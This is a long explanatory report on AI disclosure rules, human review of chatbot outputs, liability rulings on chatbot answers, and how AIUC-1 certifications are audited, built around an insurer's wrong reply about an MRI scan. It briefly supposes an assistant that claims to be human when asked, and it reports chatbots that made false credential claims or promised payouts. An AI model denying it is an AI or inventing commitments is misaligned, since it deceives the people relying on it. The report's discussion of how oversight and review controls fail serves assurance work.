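The log helps the insurer investigate a reply after a member complains. Disclosure comes earlier, when the member can still decide how much to rely on the reply. Most of the rules require a company to say that it uses AI, but few require it to say whether a person has checked an output or how to challenge one.

### The five controls of E016

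E016, AIUC-1's mandatory requirement on disclosure, has five controls, all of them core. The typical evidence comes from myctrl.tools.

| Control | What the company does | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| E016.1 | Puts a notice on chats and automated messages | Screenshot of "You're chatting with AI", a banner, or a notice in an email or text message |
| E016.2 | Gives a spoken notice at the start of a call | Recording, or a screenshot of the transcript |
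| E016.3 | Labels generated media and documents so that software can detect them | Metadata in the file, a watermark, or a classifier that recognises the content |
| E016.4 | Tells users when an agent is acting on its own | A status line such as "AI is handling this", or a message that an agent completed the request |
| E016.5 | Makes sure the system admits to being AI when someone asks | Transcript of its reply to "Are you AI?" |

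Most of this evidence shows one screen on one day. If the insurer's assistant also answers text messages, a screenshot of the website doesn't show that members who text it get a notice.

The evidence for E016.5 is the weakest. If the assistant claimed to be human in 5% of the conversations where someone asked whether it was, a single test would miss the fault 95% of the time. A tester who asked 60 times would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The questions should vary too, because members are more likely to write "Is this a nurse?" or "Can you get your manager?" than "Are you AI?"

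A disclosure can also meet E016.4 but come too late. A message that an AI agent has completed a request would count as evidence, but if the agent has just cancelled a member's policy, the member needed the notice before the cancellation.

### Article 50 and its dates

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. It contains four duties:

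- Article 50(1): providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI.
- Article 50(2): providers of generative systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Article 50(3): deployers must inform people when they use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric data.
- Article 50(4): deployers must label deep fakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

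Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are stricter than E016 about what counts as a notice. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough, nor is a line in the terms and conditions or a general statement that the website uses AI. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings, such as insurance, health advice and complaints. A European insurer with the same assistant could pass E016.1 with a single banner and still not meet the guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

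Companies can leave out the notice if the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't.

For agents, the guidelines add that people should be told who the agent is acting for. If the insurer's agent phones a clinic to move an appointment, it should tell the receptionist that it is an AI system and which member it represents. E016 covers only the disclosure that the caller is an AI system, and it refers to informing "users", a term that arguably excludes the receptionist.

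Generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. This extra time never applied to the notice under Article 50(1). Unless an exemption applies, companies must label text published on or after 2 August, even if they generated it earlier, but not text published before then.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the duties to mark and label content. It doesn't cover the chatbot notice. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the marking section.

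Marking works badly for short replies. According to the Code, watermarks lack even basic reliability in text shorter than about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The assistant's wrong answer about the MRI scan was 15 words long, and it would carry no metadata once the member pasted it into an email. The Code's optional techniques include logging, which means keeping exact copies of outputs so that a company can look up a text later. An insurer that keeps a proper log can already do this.

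### Whether people act on a notice

The Commission's guidelines say that people need to know they are dealing with AI so that they can adjust their trust and avoid relying on it too much. The Code, however, says that labels on published content are not meant to show whether the content is trustworthy.

There is some evidence that people notice labels. For the Code, the Commission tested several designs of an "AI" icon in multiple EU countries. People noticed all of them, and icons with an added word such as "modified" scored significantly higher on noticeability and clarity. However, noticing an icon doesn't mean a person will check the facts. The tests also covered trust, but the Code's summary doesn't report whether it rose or fell.

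Experiments suggest that knowing AI produced an output isn't enough to make people check it well. The physicians in the Pakistani trial and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the advice they received came from AI, and bad advice still swayed their decisions. Neither experiment included people who thought the advice came from a human, so they don't show that a notice has no effect. But an insurer's members will probably find mistakes harder to spot than the physicians did, because they know less about plan clauses than physicians know about diagnosis.

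The notice would be more useful to members if it gave them something to check. The insurer could show half of its members the usual banner and the other half a banner with a link to the relevant clause, then count how many in each group read the clause or phoned before booking treatment. The insurer should keep the extra wording for replies where a mistake is expensive, because people stop reading banners they see all the time.

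### The exemption for human review

Suppose a European insurer publishes an AI-written article comparing treatments for back pain. Public health is a matter of public interest, so under Article 50(4) the insurer has to label the article unless it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The assistant's replies to individual members fall outside this rule because the insurer doesn't publish them.

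The Commission requires the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar doesn't count as review, and neither does a check by another AI system. The exemption lapses if an AI tool makes substantive changes after the reviewer has signed off. If the insurer has AI condense the approved article for a newsletter, for example, it must either label the short version or have somebody review it.

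This rewards a publisher for having a competent person read the text and for naming who is responsible. Readers probably benefit more from that than from a label, which doesn't make an article more accurate. But a publisher who fears that a label will put readers off also has a reason to claim a review that hardly took place.

A website might publish 300 AI-written articles a day and employ two editors. If each editor can do six hours of careful reading a day, they have 2.4 minutes per article, which is enough to skim it and fix a typing error but not to check its facts. The site can still have a written review policy, a named editor and a public contact address.

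The Code makes such a nominal review hard to detect. A signatory without established editorial procedures must have a policy that describes its review measures and staffing, but it doesn't have to document individual reviews. The careless site's documentation could therefore look much like a careful publisher's. Readers can't easily detect a nominal review either, because an unlabelled article may have been written by a person, generated by AI and properly reviewed, or published in breach of the law.

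An authority could still divide the editors' hours by the number of articles, or check the facts in a random sample. These checks would be easier if publishers recorded who reviewed each article, when, and which facts they checked. Keeping these records would take the site two and a half hours a day, at 30 seconds an article. The Code lets signatories record more about their reviews but doesn't require it. Requiring it would make the exemption much harder to abuse.

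Customer service creates a similar incentive. Under the guidelines, a company doesn't need the Article 50(1) notice for AI-drafted replies if its staff properly review them, send them themselves, and act as the customer's main contact. It isn't enough that a person could step in. An employee who sends 100 drafts an hour has 36 seconds for each, and a company that called this proper review could stop telling customers about the AI.

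### AI involvement, human checking and ways to contest

A member who reads the MRI reply may want to know whether AI wrote it, whether a person checked it, and what to do if it seems wrong. The rules cover these questions very unevenly.

| What the person wants to know | AIUC-1 | EU AI Act | Data protection law in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | Yes, under E016 | Yes, under Article 50, with exceptions. From December 2027, Article 26(11) also covers high-risk systems that make or help to make decisions about people | Companies must tell people about significant decisions made by software alone |
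| Did a person check this output? | Only for an agent's actions, where E016.4 gives work "without human oversight" as an example | Article 50 doesn't require companies to say | Only indirectly, through the notice that software alone made the decision |
| How can I contest it? | C009 includes a way to report problems, but it is optional | People can complain to an authority about a missing notice. Publishers that use the review exemption should give contact details | People can contest significant automated decisions and have a person review them |

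Under the AI Act, a member can complain if the assistant doesn't disclose that it is AI. But if the assistant discloses this and then makes a false statement about cover, the member can't use Article 50 to get the statement corrected.

The insurer could answer all three questions in three sentences: "An AI system wrote this answer. Nobody has checked it yet. If you plan to rely on it for treatment, call this number first." Neither AIUC-1 nor Article 50 requires the last two sentences for an ordinary reply, though they would have helped the member with the MRI scan most.

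A "checked by a person" mark could do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing. It would have done so for the MRI reply, which the reviewer approved after comparing it with an old edition of the plan. "A benefits reviewer compared this with clause 6.2, 2025 edition" would be better, because it describes the check and the member might notice that the edition is out of date.

### Who is liable for a chatbot's answer

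In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the discount after the flight, but another page on the airline's website correctly said that passengers have to apply beforehand. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a Canadian tribunal.

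In 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises* reports that the tribunal considered the airline as responsible for its chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal also held that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step, since earlier cases had concerned automated tools that people had programmed in advance.

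The MRI complaint is similar. The assistant gave a wrong answer about a condition the member had to meet beforehand, and the right answer was in the current plan. On the tribunal's reasoning, the insurer couldn't defend itself by pointing to the 2026 edition. But an American court doesn't have to follow a small Canadian tribunal, and the terms of an insurance contract may lead to a different result.

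A German court went further in May 2026. A cosmetic treatment company's chatbot had falsely told users that the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and had given them two specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it using only correct information from the company's website, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes.

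The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point and treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. It reasoned that the company controlled the chatbot, as shown when the company had the fault fixed after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. The company now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with Moffatt. The ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

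Later that month, a Munich court applied similar reasoning to AI summaries in a search engine. LG München I (2026) held the operator directly liable for false statements about companies because the summaries were its own content, not search results. The operator therefore couldn't rely on the legal protection search engines have for other people's content.

A Chinese case had the opposite result. A general-purpose chatbot gave a user wrong information, then promised to pay ¥100,000 if its answer proved wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued, but the court dismissed the claim, and the promise didn't bind the developer, according to Gowling WLG. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the developer had taken reasonable care by using the industry's common accuracy measures and warning users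 that answers might be wrong.

These rulings rest on different laws, so they don't establish a general rule. Still, a company seems to run a greater risk when its chatbot answers questions about the company's own services, where the company has the facts and customers expect it to know them. A warning that AI can make mistakes helped the developer in Hangzhou, but the court in Hamm rejected the argument that everyone knows this. The insurer shouldn't rely on its AI notice as a defence.

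Human review may help a company show reasonable care where liability depends on it. Review can also weaken the company's defense, as with the insurer, whose log records that an employee approved the wrong MRI reply while there was still time to warn the member. Under the approach in Hamm, review helps mainly by stopping a false answer before anyone sees it. A rule that held every statement about a doctor's qualifications for review would have caught all three answers.

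### Model developer, agent vendor and deploying company

An insurer often buys its assistant from a vendor, which builds it on another company's model. Article 50 gives these companies different duties:

- The model developer has no explicit duty under Article 50 if it supplies only the model, although the Commission encourages it to build in marking.
- The agent vendor is normally the provider. It has to build in the notice and the machine-readable marks, and make sure they work whoever uses the product.
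- The insurer is the deployer. It has to label the deep fakes and public-interest articles that it makes with the system.

An insurer that develops the assistant and runs it under its own name is the provider as well. It can also become a provider by modifying somebody else's system, for example by training it on new data, and putting the result into service under its own name.

Customers don't have to work out this division before they complain. The company in Hamm couldn't pass responsibility to the contractor it said had built its chatbot. An insurer in the same position might recover money from its vendor afterwards, depending on their contract.

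AIUC-1 has a place to write the division down. E017, an optional requirement on transparency, includes a supplemental control (E017.3) for documenting which responsibilities belong to the platform and which to the company that deploys it. The standard's example covers only security, so two companies could complete the document without deciding who corrects a wrong answer. For the insurer and its vendor, a useful version would settle at least these points:

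- The insurer removes old plan editions, and the vendor shows it which documents the assistant can search.
- The vendor builds the AI notice, and the insurer doesn't hide or reword it without asking.
- The insurer sets the flagging rules and reviews the flags, and the vendor reports any fault in the detector.
- The vendor hands over the full record of a disputed conversation within two working days.
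- The vendor gives notice before it changes the model, so that the insurer can test its own questions first.

The first point would have prevented the MRI complaint. Without it, the vendor could reasonably have assumed that the insurer maintained its own documents, while the insurer assumed that the search tool always picked the newest document.

AIUC-1 also has companies plan for serious failures. E002 covers outputs that cause customers significant harm, and E003 covers invented facts that cost customers substantial money. The core controls for both include a procedure for telling customers what happened and what the company is doing about it, and immediate steps such as freezing the system. Arranging for lawyers and insurance claims is supplemental. The core controls don't specify whether or how the company compensates anyone.

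The MRI reply might not trigger either plan. E003 may not apply because the assistant took its answer from a real but outdated clause rather than inventing it. Whether E002 applies depends on whether $1,900 counts as significant harm. A company can settle such questions in advance by defining its types of incident, but doing so is supplemental under both requirements.

The insurer should also add up the losses from the same fault, rather than treat each complaint as a separate small problem. Of the 212 members who got replies based on the old edition, 151 had already had their treatment. If the insurer refused 40 of their claims, at $1,900 each, those members lost $76,000 in total. One named person should decide whether to pay the claims and whether to ask the vendor for a share.

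## Auditing the controls and reading the certificate

An employer choosing a health plan for 3,000 staff can't inspect the insurer's flagging rules, review queue or logs. If it asks whether the insurer's AI assistant is safe, the insurer may show it an AIUC-1 certificate. The employer then has to find out what the auditor looked at, because a company can earn the certificate with or without human review.

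### From scoping to certificate

Suppose the insurer applies in August. It sets the scope, which covers the assistant that answers members, its current model, the documents it searches and the functions it can call. The insurer also picks an accredited audit firm, which collects evidence about the controls and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate itself, according to its *Response to Consultation*.

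According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a vendor of customer service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months. If AIUC issues the insurer's certificate on 1 October, the retests are due in January, April and July, but the audit firm doesn't have to recheck the review queue until the following autumn. An employer that reads the certificate in August is relying on evidence about the reviewers that is at least ten months old.

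KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, put its aIQ Capture platform through more than 900 technical tests, CFO Dive reports. The tests covered invented facts, questions in high-risk fields, content safety and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent). They found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

Companies can now choose from several audit firms. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation. BSI, the British standards body, also audits the operational controls.

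The partnership that AIUC and the AICPA announced on 19 October 2026 may change what a buyer receives. Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. The SOC 2 examination could help with human review if it produces a Type 2 report, but the accountant tests the controls in management's own description of the system. If the insurer leaves its review workflow out of that description, both documents the employer receives could omit the reviewers.

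### What the evidence for C007 shows

Most of the typical evidence for C007 consists of documents and settings. The examples in the table come from myctrl.tools. The insurer could have any of the failures listed there even if its evidence were in perfect order.

| Control | Typical evidence | What the auditor can conclude | A failure that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C007.1, definition | A policy that lists the criteria for high-risk outputs | The insurer has decided what to flag | Engineers never built the rule about expensive treatment into the detector |
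| C007.2, detection | A screenshot of keyword rules or a classifier's threshold | The software had these settings when somebody took the screenshot | An engineer raised the threshold a week later to shorten the queue |
| C007.3, review (supplemental) | A runbook, or the set-up of a ticket system | The insurer has named reviewers and set response targets | Seven people clear a queue that needs 19 |

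These documents show how the review process is designed. They are useful because an insurer without a written definition or a named reviewer almost certainly has no working process. But an auditor who has seen only them can't tell whether anyone actually reviewed the replies. A company might satisfy even C007.3 with a procedure document alone. Zeltser warns of the same problem across the safety domain, where many categories depend on judgement and documentation can be enough.

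The timetable makes the problem worse in the first year. Schellman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks. If AIUC's staff notice in week two that the insurer has no response targets, and the insurer writes some in week three, the auditor in week seven can see at most a month of records, which cannot show that the control worked for a year. A second annual certificate can rest on much better evidence if the auditor asks for it.

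AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that evidence from a real deployment may include activity logs, demonstrations, test results, records of how a company fixed problems, and monitoring reports, as well as approved procedures and configurations. The typical evidence for C007, however, consists almost entirely of approved procedures and configurations.

### Evidence that the review works

To test operating effectiveness, an auditor would start by picking 60 replies at random from the roughly 794,000 that the insurer's detector flags each year. The auditor would then check that a named person reviewed each reply within the target time and that the member received what the reviewer had decided.

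The auditor has to draw the sample from the detector's log. A list of reviewed items would leave out the replies that nobody reviewed. An export of closed tickets would leave them out too, because those replies are still open.

Sample size matters too. Suppose reviewers never open 5% of the flags, about 40,000 a year. A sample of 25 would miss all of these more than a quarter of the time, while a sample of 60 would miss them about one time in 20. A sample of 60 with no unopened flags is therefore decent evidence that the insurer reviews at least 95% of what it flags.

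A random sample can still miss a short breakdown in the review queue. If the queue broke down for two weeks in July, a random sample of 60 items from the whole year would include about two from those weeks on average, and about one such sample in ten would include none. The auditor should add some items from the days with the longest backlog, which the timestamps show. It should also calculate response times from those timestamps instead of accepting an average from the insurer's dashboard.

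Tracing shows that a review took place, but the review may have been poor. The wrong reply about the MRI scan would have passed this test because its review record was complete. The auditor would have found the mistake only by comparing the reply with the current edition of the plan.

So the auditor also needs evidence about the quality of decisions. A specialist could check 30 approved replies against the right documents. The auditor could also ask for the results of seeded-error tests, such as the 480 out of 600 errors that the insurer's reviewers caught in one month. The auditor should find out who wrote the seeded errors and what the insurer did after a bad month. A catch rate of 70% with a record of retraining may well be better evidence than 99% on errors that the reviewers' own manager wrote.

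These checks would not cost much. Tracing 60 replies at 20 minutes each takes 20 hours, and rereading 30 of them at ten minutes each takes another five. Desai is right that smaller firms will drop out if assurance becomes too expensive, but three or four days of an auditor's time is a modest addition to a process that lasts for weeks. A company with 20 flags a month could give the auditor all of them.

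### The quarterly tests and the human step

The quarterly tests probably don't measure the reviewers. An appendix to AIUC's submission matches AIUC-1's controls to the practices the Financial Stability Board proposed. Under performance, it lists the technical tests, from adversarial attacks to tool calls. Under human oversight, it lists no tests, only C007 and C009 if the company selects them, the supplemental review workflows, human approval for sensitive tools, and execution records.

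If a tester tricks the insurer's assistant into promising cover that the plan doesn't include, and the detector holds the reply, the tester might count this as a pass because the false promise reached nobody. But then the insurer gets credit for a review that hasn't happened. The tester might instead grade the held draft, but then the result doesn't depend on the reviewers at all. Tests of tool calls have the same limit. A tester can confirm that an agent pauses and asks permission to delete 4,000 records, but not that the supervisor who gets the request would refuse.

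The tests also can't measure how well reviewers catch mistakes if the agent rarely makes them. A tester who runs 900 scenarios and finds no serious fault has no serious mistakes to test reviewers with. That result is good news about the agent, but reviewers matter most for the mistakes the testers didn't think to test for.

AIUC could add the human step with fairly little extra work. Schellman writes that the technical evaluation examines how the system performs in production. If the insurer's flagged test replies go into the real review queue, the tester could plant 60 wrong replies among them and look up what the reviewers decided. If the reviewers caught 48, the catch rate would be 80%, give or take about ten percentage points. That estimate is rough, but it is more than C007 requires anyone to find out. The test accounts would have to look like ordinary members, because reviewers would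 soon recognise a run of strange questions from one person.

The idea should not be foreign to AIUC, which already recommends testing whether staff can stop an agent.

### Zeltser's objections

Zeltser first objects that the vendor sets the scope, including the agent's tools and data flows. An insurer could seek certification for the assistant that explains claim forms but not for the one that cancels policies, even though both might have the same name on its website.

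Scope matters even more for human review, because the reviewers often don't work for the company that holds the certificate. If the insurer buys its assistant from a vendor, the vendor can show the auditor a detector and a well-designed review screen. But the insurer's own staff use that screen, and the vendor's auditor never meets them. AIUC made the point more generally when it told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself demonstrate that a customer has properly configured and controlled its particular use.

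Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms want clients to return the next year, and Zeltser thinks that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. An auditor has little reason to ask for 60 traced replies when a competitor would accept a runbook. This pressure will probably grow now that more firms are accredited.

Zeltser considers the most important objection to be about AIUC's multiple roles. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which helped inflate the ratings.

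Schellman describes a process in which AIUC's staff help a company close its gaps before AIUC tests it, which creates a further conflict. Desai, who runs Schellman, wrote in November 2026 about a White House accord under which AI developers agreed to bring in outside assessors. The accord doesn't define independence, and Desai warned that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the same firm helped to design the controls. Desai didn't apply this to AIUC and praised its partnership with the AICPA. But the warning would apply if AIUC's staff suggested a four-hour response target to the insurer and AIUC later reviewed a favorable report on that target. Schellman's separate role as the audit firm reduces the problem. It says that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, though it also earns money from these audits.

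### How ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers get their authority

Comparing AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001 helps separate the objections particular to AIUC-1 from those that apply to nearly all certification. National accreditation bodies check the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and they can use ISO/IEC 42006 as the criteria. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises that standard as covering how a certifier selects its audit team, how much time an audit should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. The rules on audit time directly address "fast and easy" because they make it harder for a certifier to win a client by promising to finish in two days.

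The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditor first reviews the management system's design and documents, then checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks. On paper, this process puts more weight on operating effectiveness than AIUC-1's typical evidence for C007 does. However, an organisation can pass both stages without having people review its AI outputs.

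AIUC itself accredits AIUC-1's auditors, so no outside body checks the scheme or its auditors in this way. Readers of BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* can easily miss this, because it lists three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 among the reasons to choose BSI, from ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in Britain. These accreditations are good evidence that BSI knows how to audit an AI management system, but they don't cover its work on AIUC-1.

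Two of Zeltser's objections also apply to ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation defines the boundaries of its management system, and it chooses and pays its certifier. Accreditation limits the damage but doesn't remove the certifier's incentive to please its client. The real difference is the concentration of roles in one company, which a buyer should weigh most heavily.

### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

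AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a financial reason to examine agents closely, because AIUC itself would have to pay for losses on the agents it certifies. An auditor hired by a developer gets the same fee whether the agent turns out well or badly, although a careless auditor can lose its reputation or face a lawsuit, usually much later.

The argument has some merit, but it depends on the terms. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC charges $50,000 for certification and $100,000 a year for a policy that pays up to $5 million. Suppose also that a sound agent has a 1% chance of causing a full claim within the year, and a weak one has a 4% chance.

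| Case | AIUC's income | Expected claims | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound agent, AIUC keeps the whole risk | $150,000 | $50,000 | Gain of $100,000 |
| Weak agent, AIUC keeps the whole risk | $150,000 | $200,000 | Loss of $50,000 |
| Weak agent, AIUC passes nine-tenths of the premium and the claims to other insurers | $60,000 | $20,000 | Gain of $40,000 |
| Weak agent, the company buys only the certificate | $50,000 | None | Gain of $50,000 |

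AIUC loses money on a weak agent only when it keeps most of the risk. Insurers often pass risk on to others, so anyone relying on the founders' argument should check how much AIUC keeps and whether the company in question bought a policy.

Even an insurer that keeps all the risk can cover the weak agent at a profit by charging $300,000 instead of $100,000. Insurance does give AIUC a reason to measure the risk accurately, but customers see only the certificate, not the premium.

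Insured losses also leave out some harm. The outdated plan edition cost 40 members a total of $76,000. If the insurer that bought the policy had a $100,000 deductible, AIUC would pay nothing. Members who never discover that an answer was wrong make no claim either. The founders' argument is therefore stronger for large, provable losses, such as when an agent wires money to the wrong account, than for the small, scattered mistakes that make up much of a review queue.

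The 2008 crisis supports Zeltser's comparison, but it is also evidence against the argument. The rating agencies didn't pay when the securities they had rated failed. AIG, an American insurance group, was liable for the mortgage securities it had guaranteed, and it had guaranteed so many that it needed a government rescue. Having money at stake doesn't ensure good judgement, particularly when insurers collect premiums years before claims may arrive.

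Still, an insurer with real exposure should want to know how many mistakes the reviewers catch, since this affects what it will pay. An auditor who only has to match evidence to a list of controls has no such reason. If AIUC began asking its policyholders for catch rates, that would support the founders' argument better than anything they have said so far.

AIUC, which disclosed its commercial interest, told the Financial Stability Board that certification and assurance should not imply a guarantee of safety or transfer accountability from the institution that uses the system. It also warned that relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1, where one company does the technical testing for every certificate. If that company's tests miss a type of failure in human review, they miss it for every certified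 agent.

### What a buyer should ask

Companies' announcements of their certificates are a poor guide to what the certificates cover. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports BlackLine's claim to be the first platform of its kind for financial operations to earn one. KPMG is the first of the four largest accounting firms to do so, and Fieldguide is the first AI platform for audit and advisory work. When Fieldguide announced its certificate, its chief technology officer listed traceability, human oversight and guardrails as central to how its agents work, and added, "That's what AIUC-1 certifies." This may be accurate for Fieldguide, which could have selected the optional requirements, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate and would need to see the audit report.

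The employer could put these questions to the insurer:

1. Which agent and which version did the audit cover? The answer should name the model release, the tools, the data sources and the release of AIUC-1. The employer should also ask what has changed since then. AIUC counts new approval thresholds and changes to human oversight among the changes that call for a reassessment, so a cut from 19 reviewers to seven belongs on the list.
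2. Did the insurer select C007? The audit report should make this clear. If the answer is no, the employer can ask what the software does with the high-risk outputs it detects under C005. An assistant that blocks them all may not need reviewers.
3. Did the auditor see evidence for C007.3, and what was it? "A runbook" means that the process exists on paper. "Sixty flagged replies from the past year, with two exceptions" means that the auditor tested it. The exceptions are a good sign, because they suggest that the auditor looked properly and felt free to report what it found.
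4. Which review records can the employer see? It doesn't need members' names or illnesses. A monthly summary of flags, overdue items, corrections and seeded-error results would do, along with perhaps 20 anonymised records. If the insurer's staff do the reviewing and a vendor holds the certificate, these records have to come from the insurer.
5. When was the last technical test, and did it follow any output as far as a reviewer? The employer should ask for the results of the latest quarterly retest, as Zeltser advises, and check that it used the version now in service.

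Zeltser also suggests checking for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This would give the employer some assurance about how the insurer manages its AI as a whole, but it wouldn't answer the third or fourth question.

Large customers can write the answers into the contract, for example by requiring the monthly summary and notice of any cut in the number of reviewers. A firm with 12 employees cannot demand such terms, but it can ask whether the insurer selected C007 and C007.3. The insurer can answer in one email without revealing anything confidential. If it refuses, the firm should assume that nobody reviews the flagged replies.
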